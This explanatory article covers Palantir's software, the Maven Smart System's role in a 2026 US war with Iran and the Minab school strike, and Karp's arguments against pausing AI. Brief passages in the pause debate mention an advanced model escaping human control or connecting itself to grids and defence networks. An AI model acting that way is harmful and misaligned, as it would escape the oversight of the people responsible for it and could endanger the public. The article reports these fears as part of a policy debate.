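# Palantir Technologies and the push for military and government AI adoption

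## What is Palantir, and what does its software do?

Palantir Technologies is an American software company that brings an organisation's scattered data into one system, where people and AI models can act on it. Alex Karp, now its chief executive, founded it in 2003 with the investor Peter Thiel and several others. In-Q-Tel, the venture capital fund that the CIA set up, was an early investor. According to Palantir's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, the company first built counterterrorism software for US intelligence agencies, and later found that businesses had similar problems with their data. Armed forces, police, health services, banks and manufacturers now use its products. The Maven Smart System, its largest military product, helps US forces find and choose targets. The company also campaigns for governments to buy commercial AI faster.

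Palantir listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in September 2020 and has since moved to Nasdaq. Its founders kept control through three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and a small Class F carries a variable number. These extra votes give Karp, Thiel and a third founder, Stephen Cohen, just under half of the total as long as the three together keep a minimum holding. Thiel chairs the board (Fortune, 2026). For the third quarter of 2026, Palantir (2026) reported revenue of $2.313 billion, 96% more than a year earlier. Governments paid $1.146 billion of that, just under half, including $953 million from the US government. American companies paid $984 million, and Gerut (2026) noted that this was the first time they had outspent the US government.

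The company sells four main platforms. Gotham, the oldest, serves defence and intelligence agencies, which use it to combine reports and sensor data and plan missions. Foundry does a similar job for everyday operations such as production, supply and hospital bed management, and every commercial customer uses it. Apollo installs and updates the other software wherever a customer runs it, including in a public cloud, on the customer's own servers or in rougher conditions. The Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), released in 2023, connects the other platforms to large language models, which are AI systems that respond to questions and instructions in ordinary language.

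### The ontology

Gotham, Foundry and AIP all use what Palantir calls the Ontology, a shared model of the things an organisation deals with. A large organisation typically keeps purchases in one database, deliveries in another and staff rotas in a third, each with its own codes and names. Engineers connect these databases and then map them onto the model. According to Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs*, each row of a table becomes an object, such as a customer or an aircraft, each column becomes a property of that object, and relationships become links between objects.

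Much of the work is in this mapping. If the purchasing database lists a supplier by number and the delivery database lists it by name, someone has to work out that both entries refer to the same firm. If the match is wrong, everyone who uses the system sees a wrong link. This is partly why Palantir's engineers often work inside the customer's organisation.

Objects and links describe the organisation, but running it also requires actions. Palantir's *Why create an Ontology?* compares objects and links to nouns, and actions to verbs. An action is a defined change, such as rerouting a delivery or reassigning a nurse. When a user runs one, the software can write the result back to the underlying operational systems. A dashboard can show that a delivery is late, but the user has to open another program to deal with it. According to Palantir's *The Ontology system*, the calculations behind an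 action can be simple business rules, conventional machine-learning models, functions that call a language model, or longer sequences that combine several of these.

Palantir's *Object permissioning* separates access to the schema (what an aircraft record contains) from access to the data (the actual aircraft). A customer can restrict access to individual rows and columns, so that a warehouse worker sees only one region's stock. The same limits apply to AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in several steps. An agent gets its permissions from either a human user or the project it belongs to, and the software checks them at each request.

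The software's structure does not depend on the subject matter. Palantir's own examples are an airline that models flights and crews, a hospital that models patients and beds, and an armed force that connects the readiness of its units to the selection of targets. The software represents a target as a type of object, as it does a flight or a patient.

### A late delivery, step by step

*The Ontology system* describes an imaginary medical manufacturer whose plants, work orders, inbound packages, outbound shipments and customers appear as objects, drawn from hundreds of data sources. Suppose this company makes infusion pumps, and a supplier will deliver a batch of valves nine days late.

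The first part needs no language model. The carrier's system changes the expected arrival date, and the software updates that property on the package object. Links connect the package to the work orders that need the valves, the work orders to the finished pumps, and the pumps to the hospitals that ordered them. A planner can see that four work orders will stop and two hospitals will wait, without having to phone three departments. An ordinary optimisation program can then calculate whether spare valves at another plant would cover the shortage.

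A language model helps with the parts that fixed queries handle badly. The planner asks in plain English which of these hospitals could wait. The model turns the question into queries, reads the supplier's emails and the free-text notes on each order, and drafts a recommendation to move some valves from the second plant and buy the rest elsewhere. It can also fill in the stock transfer and purchase order this would require.

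The next step depends on permissions. In a similar example from Palantir, many employees might have the right to test a reallocation as a scenario, but far fewer could trigger a purchase order. If the company requires a review before purchases, a buyer looks at the proposal and the records behind it, then approves, changes or rejects it. The order goes to the purchasing system only after approval. Palantir says its platforms keep audit logs and record where data came from and every transformation applied to it. An auditor could therefore work out later who approved the order and what the data showed at the time, but could not tell from the log whether the buyer had studied the evidence.

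These controls limit what the model can do, but they don't ensure that its advice is good. A model that misreads the supplier's email can propose a purchase that is authorised but unnecessary. An out-of-date stock figure will mislead both the model and the buyer. The customer also chooses whether to include the review step and can later remove it. Palantir describes a "journey from augmentation to automation", in which feedback from earlier decisions helps the customer hand more of the work to software.

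### How AIP puts a model to work

A language model by itself only produces text. AIP gives it descriptions of tools, such as a work-order search, a cost calculation or the stock-transfer action, and the model requests one. AIP checks the request against the permissions, runs the tool and returns the result. The cycle repeats until the model has an answer or an action to propose. Customers can choose among commercial models, open-source models and models they host themselves.

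Palantir introduced the military version in April 2023 with a video of an invented incident in Eastern Europe. An operator receives an alert about enemy equipment gathering near friendly forces and asks a chat assistant what kind of unit it might be. The assistant suggests an armoured unit, and the operator has a drone take a closer look. The operator then asks for three ways to attack, and the assistant offers an aircraft, long-range artillery and a ground team with anti-tank missiles. The operator passes these options to a commander, who picks one, and the assistant then helps plan the team's route and the jamming of enemy communications.

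The video showed how questions, proposals and human approval would fit together on a screen, but it provided very little evidence of performance. Palantir had scripted the scenario, so viewers could not learn how often the model would misidentify a unit, how it would handle decoys or missing reports, or whether a hurried commander would notice a mistake.

Palantir introduces companies to its software in "bootcamps", where it builds working applications on a customer's own data within days. After one bootcamp, a clothing company began a $2.5 million pilot and then signed a contract worth $11.5 million a year.

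### Is the model a commodity?

Karp's commercial argument rests on the claim that language models are becoming a commodity, like wheat or copper, which a buyer can get from any of several suppliers at much the same quality. In a February 2026 results release, Palantir (2026) quoted him as saying that the company had been first to speak of "commodity cognition". If models are becoming a commodity, the money should go to whoever connects them to an organisation's operations.

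Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer, expanded on this argument on the November 2026 earnings call. He said that most of the economically valuable problems language models can solve do not require the most capable model, and that the difficulty is fitting a model into a workflow, meaning the whole chain of steps that produces a result. An insurer can give every clerk a faster assistant and still take just as long to issue a policy if the delay lies in the handovers between clerks. Sankar made an exception for programming, where he thinks the individual's work is the workflow. The year before, Palantir executives had put it more bluntly, telling analysts that language models on their own fail in real use (Fortune, 2025).

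In an August 2026 letter quoted by The Stack, Karp also warned organisations against handing the makers of language models "the keys to their institutions". The fear is that a company that shares its methods with an AI laboratory will end up teaching a future competitor. Palantir now sells an alternative called "Sovereign AI". The customer takes an open-weight model, one that others can download and run, trains it further on its own records in the ontology, and keeps the resulting model.

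On the November call, Palantir gave several examples in support. L3Harris, a defence contractor, adapted open models in under 48 hours. They outperformed the leading commercial model it had been using and, in preliminary results, cut costs by 95%. McCarthy, a construction firm, drafts subcontracts with an Nvidia model of 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. Sankar said that at an exercise of the US military's Pacific command, a model with 30 billion parameters did better at its task than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which he put at 3 trillion.

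These results are believable, since a small model trained for one job often beats a general one at that job. But the seller chose the examples and reported them without test sets or error rates, and GPT-5.6 Sol was no longer OpenAI's newest model. The results support a claim about repetitive work that leaves plenty of past records to train on. An organisation in an unfamiliar situation has no such records, so the more capable general model may well be worth its price there.

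Some support comes from outside the company. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) reported that American businesses were increasingly turning to cheaper Chinese models, as one would expect if buyers see models as substitutes. It also reported Karp's claim, which is harder to check, that chief executives privately tell him they get "no value" from AI tools for business.

The Information reported that Palantir develops no large language models of its own, and that in the first half of 2026 it generated $2.1 billion in cash from operations while spending only $22 million on capital investment. Other firms pay to build the models it uses. In August 2024, Palantir agreed with Microsoft to bring OpenAI's models to US defence and intelligence agencies on classified networks. That November it joined Anthropic and Amazon to offer the same agencies Anthropic's Claude models, and in October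 2025 it announced a partnership with Nvidia that included Nvidia's open Nemotron models.

Having several suppliers fits the claim that AI models are commodities. But a commodity buyer should hardly notice when one supplier drops out, and Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, presented the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic as a danger to Palantir. A replacement model has to pass the customer's tests, instructions tuned for the old model may not suit it, and a classified network requires its own approvals. Models could therefore be interchangeable over a year but still hard to swap within a week. Open-weight models ease the problem because a supplier cannot withdraw a copy the customer already runs, but Palantir and its customers still depend on Nvidia and others to keep releasing good ones.

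The suppliers can also sell directly to Palantir's customers. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Karp on the call that about half of Anthropic's customers work with Anthropic directly, according to its stock-market filing. Karp answered that Anthropic was enlarging a market that Palantir could not fully serve, and said he did not know when the two would become competitors. It is hard to divide the credit when a customer uses both companies' products, as the insurer AIG does. Anthropic's filing discusses AIG's automation of complex insurance underwriting, and Sankar said the entire workflow runs in AIP. Both accounts can be true, and finding out where the value lies would require running AIG's process with a different model in AIP, and with Claude in different software.

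Palantir says its fundamental competition, ahead of any rival vendor, is customers who might build the connecting layer themselves. It argues against building in-house by pointing to expensive failures, including a US military department that spent more than $1 billion on a planning system it never received. Most of these failures happened before AI could write software. Programming is the only field where Sankar accepts that AI assistants already fit the work, and connecting databases is programming. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Palantir's shares had been under pressure for a year because of worries that businesses might turn to models from OpenAI and Anthropic instead. A bank with thousands of engineers could plausibly build and maintain its own access controls, audit logs and links to old systems, but a hospital or a small ministry would find that much harder.

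Palantir's customers are staying so far, and those it had a year ago now spend 65% more on average. Its US commercial revenue grew by 148% in the third quarter, but the value of new US commercial contracts grew by only 11%, and David Glazer, the chief financial officer, said that several large deals ran for shorter terms than usual. He expects terms to lengthen as customers see results, but shorter contracts also make it easier for customers to leave. Investors disagree about how much future success is already reflected in the share price. The market values Palantir at $430 billion, about fifty times its forecast revenue for 2026. Karp says the US commercial business alone probably justifies that price, while the investor Michael Burry has bet against the shares.

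## How does the Maven Smart System work, and what happened when it was used in war?

The Maven Smart System gathers intelligence and battlefield data on one screen and helps US forces find targets, choose weapons to use against them and pass on the orders. It grew out of Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017 because drones and satellites were producing more video than analysts could watch. Cameron Stanley, who once led the project and is now the department's chief digital and AI officer, said people who stared at a screen for 16 hours a day got tired and missed things, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. Software that could spot vehicles or people would show them where to look.

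Google supplied some of the early image-recognition software. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter objecting to military work, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Palantir and other firms continued the work. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco (2024) counted at least 21 software and AI companies that helped build the Maven Smart System. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, tested each version in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, and engineers revised the software in 90-day cycles.

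The name Maven now covers two programmes. Around 2022 the Pentagon began to divide up the original project, and much of it went to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. The agency's programme, called Maven, became a program of record in 2023, which means it has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. The Maven Smart System is the Palantir software that commanders and their staff use. Palantir said in a 2024 press release, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, that the agency's programme supplied cloud infrastructure, software and AI for the Pentagon's wider effort to connect its forces.

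In May 2024, the Pentagon signed a five-year contract worth up to $480 million with Palantir for the Maven Smart System, initially covering five military commands. A year later, it raised the maximum to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, though it may spend less.

On 9 March 2026, nine days into the war with Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Palantir's system a program of record too, by the end of September. His memo also moved the system's administration from the geospatial agency to Stanley's office. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that program-of-record status was as permanent as a Pentagon programme can get. Probasco expected the new status to push the armed services into organising training and maintenance, but worried that it would slow a system that had grown quickly because it had so little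 structure. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. On 22 September, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described the change as something Feinberg had ordered.

### From sensor to decision

The system combines several kinds of software, and each can fail in different ways. First, computer-vision models scan drone and satellite images and mark objects that might matter, such as vehicles or launchers. An analyst reviews the marked image and, with a few clicks, turns it into a "detection" that others can work on. The models are less reliable when conditions differ from those in their training data. Soldiers told Probasco that one algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and that developers then improved it.

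Data fusion places the detection on a shared map with radar tracks, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces. This is Palantir's Ontology applied to a battlefield. Stanley said it saves commanders from checking eight or nine separate systems. Fusion makes records easier to find and compare, but it doesn't correct outdated ones.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that language models such as Anthropic's Claude scanned and summarised relevant documents for Maven's users. Other parts of the system suggest possible targets, help staff rank them, and compare ways of attacking each one, including the fuel and munitions required.

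People approve the strike, while the software sends the request up the chain of command, passes the approved order to a firing unit, and stores the damage assessment afterwards. Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wanted to remove people from this process altogether, although people familiar with Palantir's ambitions expected language models to take on more of the planning. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, warned Albergotti of a more immediate risk, that people will rely too much on what the machine shows them and cut their own review short.

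A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that software proposing targets for people to review is very different from software that a force uses to command its attacks. The official thought program-of-record status could move Maven towards the second use.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven's efficiency is Probasco's comparison with a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 staff to handle targets that had to be hit quickly, and many people consider it the most efficient in US military history. Probasco reported that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match its performance with about 20 people.

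Between June 2023 and February 2024, Probasco's team gathered evidence for the comparison by interviewing current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and by attending one development exercise. The two cells could not have the same targets, because the Iraq cell worked in a war against an enemy trying to hide, while the corps was practising, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds fired at practice targets. Probasco was studying how the military built the system, and left out operational details because the system was still in use.

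A hundredfold saving in staff would be remarkable, and so would a much smaller one. But 20 people could work as fast as 2,000 and still choose the wrong building more often, especially if some of the staff no longer involved used to check the evidence. Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

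### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Stanley told a conference in September that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day.

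The war also brought in users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, told the same conference that the number of people using Maven had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September. By then its uses went well beyond targeting. Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that it also supported logistics, readiness and budgeting.

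These figures show that the military relied heavily on Maven and that demand for it is real, but not how many of the 13,000 strikes hit what the planners thought they were hitting, or how many the military could have carried out without Maven. Many fixed targets were probably on American lists years before the war.

The pace of strikes did not settle the war either. Nearly nine months after it began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Stanley himself said that the Pentagon was very good at using data tactically but not at connecting its supply chains, which it would need to do to sustain such a campaign for months or years.

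Outsiders can do little to check how well the system performs. When DefenseScoop asked about Maven's use, Palantir referred its questions to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security. The former senior defence official was unconvinced by that reason because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was posting videos of strikes online, but also rejected the idea that AI was running the war.

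### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base, but was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, the school also gained public entrances, a sports field and brightly painted walls, and had had an online presence for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled the building as military, and officers at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, reportedly used that data to set the coordinates.

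Accounts of the strike differ. Just Security described three missiles hitting the compound, the second of which struck a prayer room where the principal had moved the pupils. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two missiles hit the school a short time apart. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the mission found that the first struck the lower floor and the second the upper floor, where children had gone.

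The reported death tolls also differ. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) says that Minab's prosecutor reported 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Just Security reported at least 165 dead. Iranian state media gave the figure as 168, but news organisations disagree about what it covers. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News, gives 168 as the total, whereas *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) gives 168 children and 14 adults.

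Most accounts agree that American planners relied on old information about the building, but they differ on why nobody corrected it. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who maintain the target lists. They said the base would have been a "deliberate" target, one that planners select in advance from a list built up over decades. Reviewers recheck these targets in the last day or two before a strike, and if something seems odd they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this. On this view, more AI might have saved the school, since even an internet search would have shown that it was there.

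CNN's sources put more of the blame on commanders. They said military databases contained warnings that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), relaying CNN's report, added that the warnings appeared in the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the database. The reported warnings are hard to reconcile with Albergotti's account, in which reviewers had little reason to doubt their outdated information.

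In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article that relayed the investigation, the review found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. The headline goes too far, because AI was only one of several causes. "Overreliance" is also vague, and could mean that analysts trusted a target because the software presented it, or that managers expected software to replace checks that people used to make.

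In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian deaths, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Hegseth had first polled top commanders, who all wanted to keep it intact, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering restoring part of it.

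None of these accounts shows that an AI model picked out the school. Just Security raised the possibility that Maven or a similar tool had taken in the old target codes without checking them and made them seem more reliable than they were, though officials had called an AI error unlikely. On-screen warnings can reduce that danger only if commanders act on them, and according to CNN's sources, commanders had warnings but prioritized speed.

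The UN mission published its findings on 17 September. It concluded that the missiles hit the building the Americans had aimed at, which does not mean the Americans knew it was a school. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report, the mission said that US forces had failed to properly verify intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site before acting on it. It found reasonable grounds to believe that this was a war crime, an indiscriminate attack carried out recklessly. The mission used satellite images, videos, munitions analysis and interviews, but Washington did not answer its three letters, so the mission's account of what the Americans knew is less certain than its account of the damage.

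Just Security had argued instead that failing to verify the target broke the laws of war, but that a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. It said commanders were unlikely to be liable without evidence that someone had warned them about the building. CNN's later reporting makes it more important to find out whether anyone did, although a general warning about old data is not the same as a warning about a school.

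The White House and State Department rejected the UN findings. President Trump, who had first blamed Iran, said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. The Pentagon's investigating officer reportedly submitted a report to Central Command in April. Lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published it by mid-September.

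### Maven without Claude

During the war, the Pentagon was also removing Claude from Maven. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that defence software be available for "all lawful purposes", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

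Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons might not have ruled out Maven, since people approve the strikes. The two sides were arguing about whether a supplier may set such limits at all.

The Pentagon made the designation under two laws, and the courts have split. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. On 13 October the company asked for a rehearing, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

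The Pentagon moved Maven off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had switched months earlier. Maven's users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. He was defending his own department's decision and gave no test results, but the switch supports Palantir's claim that customers can replace one language model with another, given a few months. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

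### Use by allies

Like Palantir's other software, Maven limits what each user can see, which makes it easier to share with foreign forces. Probasco reported that this helped NATO members take part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. NATO bought its own version of the system for its operational command in 2025, and Poland agreed to a $300 million contract with Palantir in November 2026.

Ukraine has used Palantir's software since the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion. Karp told Reuters in early 2023 that the company was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, a claim outsiders cannot easily check.

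The company's work with Israel has drawn the most protest. In January 2024 Palantir formed a partnership with the Israeli defence ministry to support what it called "war-related missions", and demonstrators have since accused it of helping to kill Palestinians in Gaza. Some critics have linked the company to Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israeli forces reportedly used to list people and buildings to attack. Palantir replied that both systems predated the partnership and were independent of its work, and that it was proud to support Israel.

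## Why does Palantir say governments must adopt AI faster, and what has it asked for?

Karp argues that democracies will lose the power to deter their enemies if rivals such as China get ahead in military AI. Palantir also argues that governments waste years and billions of dollars commissioning software they could buy ready-made, a complaint that goes back to its 2016 lawsuit against the US Army.

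### The argument from rivalry

Karp made the military case in a New York Times essay, *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (2023), named after the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. He was answering an open letter, with more than 33,000 signatures, that called for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI. His argument has four premises:

1. Democracies need military force as well as moral appeal, and in this century that force will depend on software.
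2. Rivals will build AI weapons whatever the United States does.
3. A threat deters only if it is credible, so a country that hesitates over military AI weakens its position in negotiations as well as in battle.
4. Many of the engineers who could build these systems owe their success to the United States but refuse to do military work.

Karp concludes that the United States and its allies must press ahead and that the engineers should help. He relies for the third premise on Thomas Schelling, a game theorist who wrote in the 1960s that "the power to hurt is bargaining power".

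In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, a Palantir colleague, expanded the complaint about engineers into a history of their industry. They argue that Silicon Valley grew up on government and military research, then put its talent into advertising and consumer apps. DW reported that Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book on X in April 2026. The passages that the political scientist Daniel Drezner quotes in *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild* repeat parts of the 2023 essay almost word for word and add that national service should be a universal duty.

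The summary also said that AI would replace nuclear weapons as the basis of deterrence. Karp gave a reason for this in 2024, saying that the West was very unlikely to use a nuclear bomb but that its adversaries might. He thought a three-front war against China, Russia and Iran was "very likely" and wanted the Pentagon to keep developing autonomous weapons at full speed (Fortune (2024)).

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that stopping altogether would be a mistake, not how fast to go or which systems to build first. They also concern armed forces, and give little reason for a health or benefits agency to hurry.

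### Dangerous, but no pause

Karp accepts that AI is dangerous. In his 2023 essay, he wrote that even the people who build language models do not know how they work, and that fears about their development are "not unjustified". He wanted engineers and regulators to limit the ability of AI programs to connect themselves to electrical grids, defence networks and air traffic control. *Palantir CEO's Stark Warning* (gentic.news, March 2026) quotes him as saying that without adversaries he would be "very in favor of pausing this technology completely".

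In September 2023 Palantir was one of eight companies that signed voluntary AI safety commitments at the White House. Another seven, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed in July. The companies promised to test models before release, protect them from theft, share information about risks and help people recognise AI-generated content. Some of these promises required little of Palantir, since it builds no language models.

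Karp gave a fuller account of the rules he wanted in his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), submitted to a Senate meeting on AI and national security on 6 December. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 outside speakers, including eight executives of technology or defence companies and two people from civil liberties groups. Karp told the senators that a pause would be unwise and impossible. He asked them to reaffirm human oversight of military AI and to let each sector develop its own rules, arguing that no single standard could fit them all.

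Palantir's *Response to the Office of Science and Technology Policy*, sent to the White House the same year, describes what such rules might contain. Developers would document how they trained a model, what it is for and where it fails, and the software would keep logs of its use. The response lists four prominent risks to national security: unclear responsibility, models that become outdated, too little realistic testing, and foreign interference. Its remedies include investment in data platforms, which Palantir sells.

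Sector-specific rules suit a tool with a known use, such as a program that reads X-rays. They work less well for a general model that could help someone attack a power grid, since the danger exists before any hospital or bank adopts it. Palantir partly recognises this in its response, saying that developers of general-purpose AI should name and restrict problematic uses. But its four risks don't include an advanced model escaping human control, which many supporters of a pause fear most.

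That fear became front-page news in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the leading laboratories to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed it. The White House pushed back, according to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026).

Karp told CNBC a few days later that the debate was really about liability. He said that AI laboratories absorb their business customers' data and that those customers will sue (Novak (2026), *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability*). In his view, a company that also says it might destroy a tenth of the world cannot ask investors to carry that risk. He thinks the laboratories will therefore offer the government something like half of their business in exchange for protection. In March he had described nationalisation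 as a punishment that Silicon Valley should expect if companies took away white-collar jobs and also let down the military (Fortune (2026)).

Karp offered no evidence of the laboratories' motives. He also doubted that Anthropic would ever file to go public, but it had filed by November. Even if the laboratories do want protection from lawsuits, they could still be right that their products are dangerous. His other demand, that a company that discloses a grave risk should have to explain what it is doing about it, is harder to dismiss.

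### Objections to the race

Racing could make both sides less safe. If the United States and China each skip six months of testing because they expect the other to do the same, neither gains a lead, and both end up with weapons they understand less well. Senator Edward Markey drew this lesson from the same history as Karp in Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*. Markey emphasizes that Oppenheimer later called for containing the bomb and that officials ignored his calls for international cooperation.

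Karp replies that either America or China will dominate AI, and that "you will have far fewer rights if America's not in the lead", as Gizmodo quoted him. He accepts "huge dangers" from surveillance in exchange for that lead. This is a serious answer to people who worry about what their own government will do with AI, but not to those who worry about an accident or a loss of control, which would hurt the winner too.

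Some safety researchers have proposed pauses designed with rivalry in mind. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving suggests that one leading laboratory stop training more capable models, move its staff to safety work and products, and resume if others do not follow. This would test Karp's second premise while limiting what the laboratory gives up, although Irving admits that companies rarely act on evidence as ambiguous as a rival's response.

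Paul Christiano, who once led the safety team at OpenAI and recently joined its board, cites China as a reason for a temporary pause. He wants laboratories to stop work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Otherwise China could steal the most powerful system just as it is improving fastest, and American developers would then feel unable to slow down even if they saw it going wrong.

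The second premise also needs better evidence than Karp gives. In *Palantir's Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex* (2023), David Meyer allowed that China's military AI might be advancing fast enough to justify closer ties between the Pentagon and technology firms, but noted that there was no public proof either way. Karp does not say in his essay or his Senate statement what evidence about China would justify going more slowly, so the premise could be used to support any speed. Sankar sounded less worried about Beijing in the summer of 2026. He described the threat as "suicide, not homicide" and said that the United States was more likely to hold itself back, through power shortages and opposition to data centres (*Palantir CTO says the power grid is a bigger AI threat* (2026)).

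In arguing against a pause, Karp also conflates developing AI with using it. Most proposals would pause the training of more powerful models, not the use of existing ones. An army could still connect its databases and train its staff during such a pause. If Sankar is right that the most capable model is seldom necessary, Palantir's military customers would still have most of what they need. The exceptions could be important, since a stronger model might find weaknesses in an enemy's networks that a weaker one would miss.

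Palantir also has a commercial interest in faster adoption. Meyer warned readers to beware of that interest, and added that technology firms tied closely to the US military might lose the trust of allied countries. Karp's essay acknowledges Palantir's stake and says that the company's interests and the country's are "fundamentally aligned". His argument could still be sound, but his specific requests deserve closer checking than his general warning.

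Karp asked the Senate to raise AI's share of the Pentagon budget to 1%. The Pentagon had requested $842 billion for fiscal 2024, including $1.8 billion for AI, or about 0.2%. Karp's proposal would raise AI spending to $8.42 billion, an increase of $6.62 billion in a single year. He said the money should give troops the most advanced commercial software, but did not explain why 1% was the right share or what the Pentagon should give up to pay for it.

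Spending has since risen, but changes in the budget categories make the increase hard to measure. The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request was the first to list autonomy separately, at $13.4 billion, or about 1.4% of a $961.6 billion total. Most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, including $9.4 billion for aircraft. The autonomy figure therefore exceeds Karp's 1% mark only if the vehicles count as AI.

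### The lawsuit over commercial software

The argument about purchasing began with the Distributed Common Ground System, the Army's main system for combining intelligence. Some units in Afghanistan had found it hard to use and asked for Palantir's software instead. For the next version, the Army sought a single contractor to develop and integrate the system. Palantir said it already sold a product that could do much of the work, and sued in June 2016.

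Palantir's case rested on the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, a 1994 law that tells agencies to buy existing commercial products where practicable. Before an agency commissions something new, it must research the market to see whether a commercial product could meet its needs, with modification if necessary. The reasoning is that a company with many customers has already paid to develop its product and found many of the faults.

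The Court of Federal Claims ruled for Palantir in October 2016. The court found that the Army had not properly determined whether commercial products could do the job, and barred it from awarding the contract until it had. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2018. Neither court held that Palantir's product was better or ordered the Army to buy it, although the Army later did. The ruling gave suppliers a way to enforce the preference for commercial products, which agencies had often treated as a formality.

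Karp asked the Senate for a stronger rule, saying Congress should require the Pentagon to buy a commercial product whenever one is available and AI software is the core of the purchase. The 1994 law gives agencies some discretion through the word "practicable". Under Karp's rule, disputes would instead be over what counts as "available", and an agency might have to accept a product that did 80% of what it wanted. Karp also wanted the Pentagon to buy software only from companies whose core expertise is software, which would put traditional weapons makers at a disadvantage.

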